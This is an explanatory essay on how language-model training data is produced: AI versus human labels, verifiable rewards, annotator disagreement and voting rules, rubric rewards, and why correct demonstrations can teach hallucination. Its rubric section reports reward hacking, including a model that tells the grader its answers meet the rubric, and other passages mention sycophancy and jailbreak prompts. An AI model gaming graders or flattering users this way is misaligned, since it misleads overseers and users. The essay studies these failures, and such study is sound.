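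The 2023 experiment is still the best evidence that AI labels help by human standards, because it used human raters. It covered only everyday tasks that most people can judge.

### Labelling hate speech and restaurant reviews

Classification allows a more direct test because researchers can compare a trained classifier's decisions with human labels. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues trained small classifiers to detect anti-immigrant hostility in German comments on political parties' TikTok accounts. Crowdworkers labelled 3,800 training comments for $316. GPT-5.2 labelled the whole pool of about 26,000 for $28, after a cheaper model had filtered out comments on other subjects for $6.

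The researchers tested the classifiers on comments that several people had labelled and scored them by macro-F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, gives hostile and other comments equal weight, and has a maximum of 1. The best classifier scored 0.771 when trained on GPT-5.2's labels and 0.726 when trained on the human ones. GPT-5.2's labels also produced higher scores on two of the other three classifiers, but on the fourth the human labels did better, by 0.740 to 0.718. With only 3,800 labels from each source, scores were roughly equal on three classifiers and higher with GPT-5.2's labels on one. Those 3,800 GPT-5.2 labels cost $4.10. An equal number of GPT-5.2 labels was therefore about as useful as the human ones, and far cheaper.

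The share of comments that GPT-5.2 marked as hostile depended on how the researchers asked the question. When they asked first whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration, and then whether it portrayed those groups negatively, GPT-5.2 marked 21.8% of the pool as hostile, close to the 21.7% rate in the human test set. When they combined the two questions into one, it marked 30.2%. The researchers had split the question because human annotators agreed poorly in a pilot, and the split also helped GPT-5.2.

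The AI labels also led to different errors. GPT-5.2 marked comments about border control as hostile 49 percentage points more often than people did. Classifiers trained on its labels were also more confident when wrong. They had more than 90% confidence in 11–30% of their errors, compared with 2–14% for classifiers trained on human labels. Moderators who review only low-confidence decisions would therefore miss more of the mistakes made by classifiers trained on AI labels.

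Experts can still be the better choice for harder labelling tasks. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) compared labels from crowdworkers, students, an expert and Google's Gemma 3 27B on 1,000 German sentences from restaurant reviews. The source of the labels hardly mattered when annotators only had to decide whether a sentence was positive or negative about the food, service or price. When they also had to mark the exact phrase being judged, a fine-tuned Llama model scored 71.5 out of 100 with the expert's labels, 69.3 with the students', 66.2 with Gemma's and 65.5 with the crowdworkers'. The expert had also worked on the original dataset, which may have helped. Consistency was a poor guide to quality, since Gemma's labels for the harder task matched about 90% of the time over repeated runs.

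AI labels are not always cheap. Donhauser and colleagues estimate that they cost at most $0.0025 per example with a model on a developer's own hardware, but about $0.36 with GPT-5.2 Pro. Three crowdworkers together cost £0.41.

### Verifiable rewards

For some tasks, a developer needs no judge. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a version of RLHF that replaces the reward model with a function that checks the answer.

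Take the earlier maths question about the boots, whose correct answer is $104. A person has written the question and the answer. In one training step, the model makes, say, eight attempts at it, each with its own working. A program extracts the final number from each attempt, compares it with 104, and awards 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Suppose two attempts are right, so that the average reward is 0.25. Each attempt's "advantage" is its reward minus the model's average reward on that problem, a definition that *CurES* (2025) sets out:

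$$
A(x, y_i) = r(x, y_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r(x, y_j)
$$

The two correct attempts get +0.75 and the six wrong ones get −0.25. Training then raises the probability of every token in the correct attempts and lowers it for the tokens in the wrong ones, in proportion to these numbers. As in RLHF, a penalty limits how far the model drifts. The model has received no worked solution, so it can learn a method that the question's author never thought of. The step is the same for a programming problem, except that the computer runs each attempt against unit tests, which pair inputs with the outputs a correct program should give.

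If all eight attempts at a problem succeed, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. As the model improves, it solves more problems on all eight attempts. Those problems stop being useful for training, just as old demonstrations do, and a person or another model has to write harder ones.

### Which tasks have checks, and what the checks miss

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several domains with automatic checks, namely mathematics, programming, formal logic, factual questions that can be looked up in a database, and games with a winner. Some instructions, such as a word limit, can also be checked automatically. There is no such check for a legal memo or advice to a grieving friend.

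The same guide says that the only way such a reward can fail is by passing an answer that isn't correct. That is too generous, because checkers also reject correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes both errors with two rates: ρ⁺, the share of wrong answers that the checker passes, and ρ⁻, the share of right answers that it rejects. A correct answer then earns an average reward of 1 − ρ⁻ and a wrong one earns ρ⁺, so the gap that the model learns from is

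$$
J = 1 - \rho^{+} - \rho^{-}
$$

A checker that passes 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones leaves 70% of the training signal. If the errors were random, training would still push the model in the right direction, only more weakly.

*Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) stresses that real checkers tend to repeat the same mistakes. A maths checker might always reject "1/2" when the key has "0.5", which would train the model to avoid fractions rather than wrong answers. Repeatedly accepting wrong answers is more dangerous, because the model can learn to produce them, and training can stall or collapse. One way to find a checker's faults is to rewrite a correct answer without changing its meaning. If the checker rejects the new version, it is certainly wrong, and nobody has to judge the case.

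Code tests are more likely to pass a faulty program than to fail a correct one. If a correct test fails, the program has a bug, but passing proves only that the program handles the tested cases. A sorting program tested only on the list 3, 1, 2 would pass if it always printed 1, 2, 3. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) therefore treats failures as far more reliable evidence than passes.

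A check on the final answer also doesn't assess the reasoning. A solution with two arithmetic slips that cancel out still gives $104 and earns full marks. *Checking the Checkers* points out that whether to count this as an error depends on what the developer wants to teach. A proof checker such as Lean examines every step of a formal proof, but someone still has to check that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Unit tests don't measure whether code is easy for a colleague to maintain.

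### The work that remains for people

AI judges replace annotators' item-by-item reading and choosing. People still write the criteria, as the two-question format for TikTok comments shows, and supply the labels used to find the judge's errors. Synthetic answers also replace human-written routine demonstrations, but training on a stronger model's answers can pass on that model's errors.

With verifiable rewards, people no longer need to grade each attempt or write a worked solution. They usually still write the question, the answer key and the tests, but each problem can now be used for many attempts. At the earlier illustrative price of $1,100 for an expert problem, a thousand graded attempts cost $1.10 each in human labour, less than the $1.25 crowd comparison. However, the checker applies any mistake in the answer key to all thousand attempts.

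The savings are therefore largest on work that was already fairly cheap, such as choosing the better of two summaries, and on expert work with a short, checkable answer. Substitutes for human annotators have taken over much less of the work on long legal, medical and financial documents. That work can't be checked automatically, and an AI judge that can't do the task well may not be able to grade it well either.

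## What should a model learn when a task has no single right answer?

Automatic checks compare answers with a key, and developers test AI judges against the choices people made. Neither method works well when careful, competent people choose differently. This happens in four kinds of case. Three of the examples below come from real requests that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected from datasets of human comparisons for *Diverging Preferences*.

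Some requests are ambiguous. When a user told a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, one answer described the server's qualities in the first person, and another imitated the screen where users type commands. Both readings are reasonable, and one more sentence from the user would have made clear which one they wanted.

Other requests are clear, but the best response depends on the user's taste. One user asked for a refried beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem, and got two imitations. No fact about beans or Carroll would help to choose between them, though knowing more about the user might.

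Conflicts of values are harder to settle. When a user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one chatbot answer listed some and another said there were none. The user's preference doesn't resolve this, because annotators who object to the first answer are concerned about the pet.

Finally, a question can have an answer that nobody can check yet, such as whether a new bridge will need major repairs before 2050. (An answer that someone could check, but that the annotator doesn't, is a different problem.)

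In all four cases, annotators can disagree without anyone making a mistake. An annotator who overlooks a wrong date and picks the worse answer has made an error, and would normally change the label after a second look. The specialists who tested GPQA's questions did this when they read the question writers' explanations and recognised their own mistakes.

| Case | What would settle it | What a model could learn to do |
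|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | A word from the user | Ask, or answer both readings |
| Matter of taste | Knowing the user | Follow the user's taste, or vary its answers |
| Conflict of values | No fact about the user alone | Follow a policy that people can defend |
| Answer nobody can check yet | Time or new evidence | Give a probability and its reasons |
| Annotator error | A second look | Give the corrected answer |

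### Measuring agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. It flatters easy tasks, because two people who guess at random between two answers still agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With *p*ₒ as the observed agreement and *p*ₑ as the agreement expected by chance,

$$
\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}
$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. InstructGPT's contractors agreed about 73% of the time. If 50% agreement is expected by chance, a rate of 73% gives a kappa of (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46, or a little under half of the possible improvement over chance.

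The same 73% agreement can also be no better than chance. If two annotators each mark 84% of answers as harmless, they will agree by chance on 0.84² + 0.16² = 73% of them, so 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0. Kappa doesn't show why people disagreed in either case, because careless annotators and thoughtful annotators with different values can produce the same kappa.

### Disagreement that more labels don't remove

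Collecting many labels for the same item can help separate noise from real disagreement. Random mistakes should scatter around one value, while two competing interpretations should produce two clusters. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) asked crowdworkers to rate how likely one sentence was to be true if another was, using a sliding scale from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After removing unreliable workers, they had 496 sentence pairs with an average of 39 labels each.

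For each pair, they set ten labels aside and fitted two statistical models to the rest. One was a single bell curve, and the other could combine several curves. For 20% of the pairs, the second model had another cluster with more than a fifth of the weight, and extra clusters generally helped to predict the labels set aside. In one such pair, the answer depended on whether swatting something has to be forceful. Most pairs showed a consensus around one answer, so the usual practice of averaging labels suits most, but not all, of this task.

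Giving workers more context didn't reduce their disagreement. In a second experiment, workers judged single words, whole sentences, and sentences that followed a full paragraph. The variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski acknowledge that fatigue may be a cause, since longer texts are more tiring to judge. But fatigue should scatter the ratings rather than divide them into distinct groups, and their measure of that division also rose, from 0.11 for words to 0.21 for sentences and 0.22 for paragraphs.

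People disagree more often when they compare chatbot answers. Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual labels behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which each have at least 10,000 pairs of answers and several annotators per pair. They counted a pair as divided if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 were divided. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

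The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs and recorded the likely causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| How to refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Whether to refuse | 5% | 4% |
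| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because disagreement over a pair can have several causes. The researchers used judgement to assign these causes, and agreed with a kappa of just under 0.6. Even so, errors are too rare in the table to explain most of the disagreement. Much of it concerns length and layout, which a developer could let users choose.

Reward models mostly fail to distinguish pairs of answers on which annotators agree from pairs on which they are divided. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores, which run from 1 to 5. Where annotators agreed on a winner, the model's scores for the two answers differed by 1.57 on average. The gap was 1.22 where annotators were divided, and 1.34 where they had strong preferences in opposite directions. Even where they agreed on a tie, it was 0.86. AI judges behave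 similarly. On MultiPref, one picked a winner in 73.8% of divided pairs and 73.1% of pairs with an agreed winner.

### What averaging does to a minority

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this split into a reward gap of

$$
r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41
$$

The reward gap of 0.41 is small, but a model that only maximises reward gives A every time. In RLHF, the penalty for drifting from the reference model allows the trained model to give B some of the time. Its odds of giving A rather than B equal the reference model's odds multiplied by *e* to the power 0.41/β, where β is the weight of the penalty. If the reference model gives the two answers equally often, a β of 1 produces A 60% of the time, and a β of 0.1 produces it 98% of the time. Developers set β for other reasons, so how often the model gives the minority's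 answer is a side effect of that choice.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that many developers also take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model. A 60% preference for A then becomes 100%, and the training data no longer show that anyone preferred B.

Comparisons also don't record how much people care. Suppose the 60% who prefer A gain 1 unit of benefit from it and nothing from B, while the 40% who prefer B gain 10 units from it and nothing from A. The average benefit of A is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, and B's is 0.4 × 10 = 4. The comparisons still favour A by 60 to 40, as they would if everyone cared equally.

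*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. In its example, a chatbot advises high-school students on college, and the hidden context is the students' income. Most of the chatbot's customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. If the company trains on these customers' comparisons, the chatbot will mention the grants less, which slightly pleases the majority and badly hurts students who need the money.

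Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always use such comparisons to rank answers by average benefit, however many comparisons it has. The ranking is correct if the hidden context acts like random noise of the same kind on every answer, which is roughly what developers assume when they treat disagreement as error. Giving more weight to intense preferences is not always an improvement, and the researchers warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

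### Borda count

With more than two answers, the result can depend on which other answers are in the data. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats each of the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, random pairs and a model that can give each answer any score.

To see the effect, add an answer C that is a clumsier version of B. Everyone ranks it just below B.

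| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now has the highest reward because it beat a weaker copy of itself, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Language models often produce such copies by expressing one idea in slightly different words across several samples. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with close neighbours, but someone has to define how similar answers must be to count as close.

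The majority could also return A to first place by lying. If they all claimed to prefer C to B, B's score would drop to 40%, C's would rise to 50%, and A would lead with 60%. Paid annotators rarely have a reason to do this, but users rating a public chatbot's political answers might.

A reward model scores all answers with the same parameters, so fitting some comparisons better can make it fit others worse. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a simple reward model can score one answer below another even when every annotator preferred the first. This can happen when fitting other comparisons better reduces the total loss by more than getting this pair right would.

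### Other voting rules and Arrow's theorem

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, compares Borda count with the many other rules for combining votes. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example in which 23 voters rank three answers. From best to worst, four voters rank them ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB, and two CBA.

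| Rule | How it works here | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Two points for each first place and one for each second: C gets 25, B 24 and A 20 | C |
| Instant runoff | C has the fewest first places and drops out; A then beats B by 12 to 11 | A |
| Ranked pairs | Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A; dropping the narrowest result, A over B, breaks the circle | B |

Any of the three answers can win, depending on a rule that the voters did not choose.

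Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, the only rules for combining individual rankings that have three desirable properties are dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always prevail. First, the rule should accept any set of individual rankings and return a consistent group ranking. Second, if everyone prefers A to B, the group ranking should place A above B. Third, the group's order of A and B should depend only on how individuals order those two.

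Conitzer and colleagues say the usual response is to relax the last requirement. Borda count violates it, as the example of answer C showed. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out sensible voting methods, but whoever trains the model has to decide which defect to accept. The theorem applies to rankings, so a developer could avoid this limit by measuring how strongly people prefer each answer, but then a rating of 10 has to mean the same thing from one person as from another.

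A model can give different answers on different occasions instead of always choosing a single winner. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities under which no alternative would be preferred on average. For the 23 voters, it gives B 64% of the time, A 27% and C 9%. "Nash learning from human feedback" trains a model towards such a mixture by having it compete against versions of itself. Halpern and colleagues report that, when each annotator supplies one comparison, this method has the best possible worst-case guarantee for average benefit. But if A and B are the only options and 60% of people prefer A, the maximal lottery gives A every time, so the people who would have gained 10 from B still get nothing.

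### Keeping the disagreement in the data

A developer could instead train on the whole spread of labels. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski recommend testing models on how well they predict the full range of human judgements. A classifier trained on the usual single labels predicted this range poorly, even when it got the most common answer right.

Collecting many labels for each pair is expensive. At the earlier illustrative price of $1.25 per comparison, 39 labels for one pair would cost about $49. The labels would also mix mistakes with real differences of opinion, and would describe only the people the developer hired. OpenAI selected InstructGPT's contractors partly for agreement with its own researchers, which removed some disagreement before labelling began.

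Adding the minority's labels to ordinary training isn't enough either. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on every annotator's label instead of the majority's, then tested whether small reward gaps identified the pairs that annotators disagreed on. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen divided pair has a smaller reward gap than a randomly chosen agreed pair. The models trained on all labels scored between 0.44 and 0.49, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

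Distributional reward models do better because they predict a range of scores for each answer. Zhang and colleagues' version outputs an average and a spread. On MultiPref, it reached an AUROC of 0.615 and predicted annotators' choices as accurately as an ordinary reward model, at about 66%. On HelpSteer2, a version that predicts the probability of each score from 1 to 5 reached an AUROC of 0.648. These models may be good enough to choose pairs for a second look, but they would still misclassify many of them.

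Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons, in which some annotators were asked to pick the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They then tested the models on "jailbreaks", prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data, without labels showing which instruction applied, scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of the jailbreaks, compared with 52% for a model trained only on helpfulness and 4% for one trained only on harmlessness.

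A distributional model at first did worse, at 32%. Scoring each answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted range reduced the figure to 13%. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. This cautious scoring works like a veto for whoever would object most. That makes sense for instructions on building a weapon, but it could also lead a model to avoid every joke or opinion that a small group dislikes. Someone still has to decide how to handle the disagreement that the predicted range shows.

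### Modelling groups and individuals

For matters of taste, the natural remedy is to learn who prefers what. If the college chatbot knew which students had low incomes, it could tell only those students about Pell Grants. Learning these differences requires more than the usual one comparison per annotator. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons from each annotator are enough to work out how preferences vary across a population. The time an annotator takes to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel.

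But students might not want to tell a chatbot what their parents earn. Personalisation also works better for some disagreements than others. A chatbot can give short answers to a user who likes them without affecting anyone else, but two people who disagree about whether it should recommend hitting dogs can't both be satisfied by getting different answers. And a model that learns each user's views may repeat them back.

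Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, distinguish three common aims for serving people with different values. A model can cover the range of reasonable views in one answer, let users steer it towards a particular view, or give each view in proportion to its support. They argue that a model should also say openly when values conflict, and should change its position for a good reason but not under pressure. In a small test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o both tended to go along with users and were poor at revising their positions for good reasons. Both models are old, so the result is better evidence about the effect of training on approval than about current chatbots.

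### Written policies

A developer can also set a policy in advance and tell annotators to follow it. For example, the policy might be that the model should ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous, or refuse if any reasonable person would object. In Anthropic's "constitutional AI", a model uses a list of written principles to revise and compare answers.

Policies make labels more consistent and give critics something specific to criticize. But people who disagree about answers will often disagree about the policy too. Conitzer and colleagues point out that someone has to decide who contributes to a constitution and how to combine their views, which brings back the original problem of settling disagreements. High agreement among annotators who follow a policy shows that the policy is clear, but the policy could still be wrong.

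AI judges can also undermine a sensible policy. Zhang and colleagues found that, on ambiguous requests, a judge gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to responses that covered several readings and 6.9 to those that asked what the user meant. They also examined the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a test that uses an AI judge, and found that whenever one model complied and another refused, the judge preferred the one that complied. A developer who chose between models by such scores would favor those that ask and refuse less, regardless of the policy.

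### Rubrics as a training signal

A rubric works like a small policy for a single request. Experts may not agree on the best answer to a patient's question, but they may agree on several things that a good one contains. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned such lists into rewards for reinforcement learning. In their simplest method, an AI judge decides whether an answer *y* to a prompt *x* meets each criterion, giving *c*ₖ = 1 if it does and 0 if not. With *w*ₖ as the weight of criterion *k*, the reward is

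$$
r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, c_k(x, y)}{\sum_k w_k}
$$

A rubric for a hypothetical question about a child's fever might give a weight of 1.0 to listing emergency signs, 0.7 to giving the right dose of medicine, 0.3 to mentioning fluids and 0.9 to not recommending aspirin. An answer that meets every criterion except the dose scores 2.2 / 2.9 = 0.76. An answer key with a single check is a rubric with one criterion, so rubrics extend verifiable rewards to tasks that need several judgements.

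Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 medical prompts and tested it on 1,000 others from HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by physicians. Here the judge received the whole rubric and gave one overall score.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score, no guidance | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
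| Rubrics written by a model | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubrics written by a model from reference answers | 35.9% |

Model-written rubrics did as well as the physicians' when the model had a good answer to draw on, and worse when it didn't. Expert knowledge still mattered, but it could come from an answer instead of a checklist. Rubrics can also supplement an answer key. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in a mathematical solution whose final answer is correct.

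HealthBench itself grades with rubrics, so it favours models that have learned to satisfy them. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked for score gains that didn't reflect better answers. They trained models on medical and scientific questions with model-written rubrics, using either a weak judge or a stronger one. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had also used for their training rewards, and the stronger one was GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models then checked the grading.

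Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge newly marked as satisfied and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Typical mistakes were passing answers that met only half of a two-part criterion or that mentioned the right topic without making the required claim. On HealthBench, the medical model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

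Better grading didn't fix the rubrics. The panel compared the medical model trained with the stronger judge to the model it started from. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

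A possible reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% for being correct or leaving something out. It's easier to list the facts a medical answer should mention than every way it might mislead. Under this weighting, a model can raise its score by writing more, and training did produce longer answers with more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether changing the weights would prevent this. Their panel also consisted of AI judges, so human readers might have been less severe. Still, HealthBench's physician-written rubrics also put most of their weight, 76%, on inclusion.

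Some models learn to seek higher marks by telling the grader that their answers meet the rubric. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes one that increasingly did this when the required derivation or explanation was missing. After 600 steps, all eight of its attempts earned full marks on 41% of prompts, so the model could learn nothing more from the rubric on those prompts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes watching for such problems by having a stronger judge from another model family regrade the answers every 20 steps.

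Rubrics also don't guarantee that people will agree. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), human raters graded students' written answers against detailed criteria. Their agreement was at least tentatively acceptable on 32 of 72 criteria in medicine, but on only 5 of 31 in economics. Clearer wording may not resolve such disagreements. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested a procedure that finds the criteria on which five AI judges disagree and rewrites them. This increased agreement among the judges but didn't bring them closer to human ratings.

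*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for human-written rubrics. It tests AI judges on 1,147 pairs of answers in which the worse one often looks better because it is longer or more polished. Judges that wrote their own rubrics picked the better answer about 58% of the time. Human-written rubrics raised accuracy by about 27 percentage points, and extra computing did not close the gap. However, two annotators drafted each human-written rubric separately, and a senior reviewer then kept the points they agreed on and removed anything subjective or ambiguous. For the question about disciplining a pet, that procedure would delete the criteria people disagree on and leave the model with no guidance on whether to answer.

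## Why might correct answers teach a model to make things up?

Even when a question has a single right answer, a demonstration that gives it can teach a model to make things up if the annotator knows the answer, or looks it up, and the model has no way of knowing it. Training on that demonstration shows the model how an informed person responds without giving it the information behind the response. The model can then learn to state a fact confidently whenever someone asks for one.

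### How the argument developed

Leo Gao (2021), in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, argued that a model trained to imitate people will be overconfident wherever they know more than it does. An expert rarely needs to ask a question or look something up, so the model learns to do so just as rarely. In theory, annotators could put everything they know into the prompt. Gao thought this impractical because people leave so much unsaid, and because nothing warns them when they forget something and the model fills the gap with a guess.

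When it launched ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) gave three reasons why false answers were hard to fix. Reinforcement learning had no source of truth, training for caution made the model decline questions it could answer, and supervised training misled the model because "the ideal answer depends on what the model knows", not on what the demonstrator knows.

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, developed the point in a talk at Berkeley in April 2023. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, he compared a model's knowledge to a graph of linked facts and fine-tuning to learning a function that reads answers from it. If a demonstration gives science fiction as the genre of *Star Wars* and that fact is already in the graph, the model learns to read it out. But if a demonstration names the spin-off film about Han Solo and the title isn't in the graph, the model learns to answer even when the graph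 lacks the fact. The people who write the demonstrations usually can't tell which facts are in the graph.

The better-informed annotator can also be a model. Schulman predicted that a smaller model trained on ChatGPT's answers would learn to hallucinate more. Goldberg adds that such a model may learn to abstain on questions it could answer, because ChatGPT couldn't answer them.

In a note from the same month, Goldberg applies the argument to requests such as "What are common causes of flu?", where the model has to rely on what it learned in pretraining. It doesn't apply to summaries of a text the user supplies, where the annotator and the model have the same source, or to stories, where there may be no facts to get wrong. When the model doesn't know the answer to a factual question, SFT can make it memorise that one answer, which does little harm but doesn't help with other questions. If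 the model generalises instead, it learns to produce something that looks like an answer.

### What minimises the loss

Gao's argument rests on an identity from probability theory. Let *h* be information that only the annotator has. With *x* as the prompt and *y* as the answer,

$$
P(y \mid x) = \sum_h P(y \mid x, h)\, P(h \mid x)
$$

The left side is how often annotators give each answer to prompts that the model can't tell apart. The right side describes drawing a value of *h* according to how likely each value is given the prompt, then answering as an annotator who had really observed that value would.

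The SFT loss is lowest, on average, when the model's probabilities equal P(*y* | *x*). A perfectly trained model therefore acts as if it had observed a value of *h* that it only guessed. It also copies the annotator's confidence, because the confident wording is part of *y*.

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) proved a general version for behaviour cloning in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*. The best imitator takes each action as often as the teacher does on average across all the situations the imitator can't tell apart.

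### A hundred birthplaces

Suppose an annotator looks up where 100 obscure people were born and writes a correct demonstration for each. Forty come from the United States and five from each of 12 other countries. The names differ, but the model has learned nothing about any of them, so they don't help it predict the country. If the model gives "United States" a probability of *q* and divides the rest equally among the other countries, its average loss on the country is

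$$
\mathcal{L}(q) = -0.4 \ln q - 0.6 \ln \frac{1-q}{12}
$$

The average loss is lowest at *q* = 0.4, where it equals 2.16. Putting 99% on the United States would raise it to 4.26, because the loss grows steeply as the probability of the country the annotator wrote approaches zero.

Abstaining also raises the loss, because the annotator never wrote "I don't know". If the model moves a share *a* of its probability to that answer, every country's probability shrinks by the same factor and the loss rises by −ln(1 − *a*). The increase is 0.11 if the model abstains 10% of the time and 0.69 if it abstains half the time, so the loss is lowest when the model never abstains.

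When asked about similar people who were not in the training data, the model always gives a country, and 40% of the time it gives "United States". Its answer is right with probability 0.4² + 12 × 0.05² = 0.19, so training on one hundred correct answers has produced a model that is wrong 81% of the time on this kind of question. A developer could make it always give its most probable answer, but it would then output "United States" for everyone and be wrong 60% of the time.

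The model's internal probabilities are well calibrated here, since it assigns a 40% probability to the United States and 40% of the people are American, but the user never sees that number. "Probably the United States" would be more honest, but an annotator who has looked up the answer has no reason to write "probably".

Schulman said in his talk that cloning can teach a model to express uncertainty, but not when to express it. Suppose the annotator replaces ten of the answers, chosen at random, with "I don't know". The loss is now lowest when the model abstains 10% of the time, whoever the question is about, and its remaining answers are wrong as often as before. If the annotator also replaced random answers about famous people, the model would start withholding answers that it knows.

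A different set of labels would work. The annotator could add 100 famous people whose birthplaces the model knows, label them with their countries, and write "I don't know" for all the obscure people. The model could then bring the loss close to zero if its internal processing distinguishes the names it knows from those it doesn't. Schulman thought that models can make this distinction, at least for simple questions. But these labels suit only this model. For a model trained on more text about the obscure people, some of the "I don't know" labels would need to be changed back to countries.

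The calculation shows where the loss is lowest, but a short training run may not get there. A model might memorise the 100 answers and change little otherwise. Goldberg says the argument "provably holds", but the proof covers only the minimum of the loss, and experiments are needed to show how real models generalise from unknown facts. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) offers a rival explanation, attributing much of the damage to new facts interfering with similar ones already stored. After learning that a fictional city called Bergadena was in Greece, a model made false statements about real cities such as Milan. Replacing the fictional city's name with a meaningless code prevented this.

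### When a guess becomes evidence

Naming the wrong country would do limited harm if the model treated its answer as a guess afterwards. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains why it often doesn't. In the paper's example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. Someone tells an expert which box to open, so the expert always gets the prize. A model trained on records of the expert's choices and their results, but not the hint, learns that the expert opens each box half the time and that a prize always follows.

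Now the model chooses. It picks a box at random, then predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half. The expert's choice was good evidence of where the prize was. The model's own choice is no evidence at all, but the model's calculation treats the two alike. Ortega and colleagues write the correct calculation with the "do" operator, which marks an action as the model's own. With θ as the position of the prize and *a* as the chosen box,

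$$
P(\text{prize} \mid a) = 1, \qquad P(\text{prize} \mid \text{do}(a)) = \sum_{\theta} P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a)\, P(\theta) = \frac{1}{2}
$$

One wrong guess can lead a language model to make several false claims that support one another, because each new token depends on the tokens it has already produced. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper, happens to guess "Maxwell", and then continues as if Maxwell were the author. Similarly, a model that has just called someone American may go on to name an American high school and university, because those details follow in biographies written by people.

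Ortega and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a model imitating an expert who picked the best of five slot machines 60% of the time. When the model treated its own past choices as evidence, it tended to repeat them, and it settled on the best machine in only one of three sample runs. When it learned only from the payouts, it found the best machine in all three. Guessing can be a sensible way to learn if the guesser sees the results, but a chatbot that gives someone a wrong birthplace usually gets no feedback.

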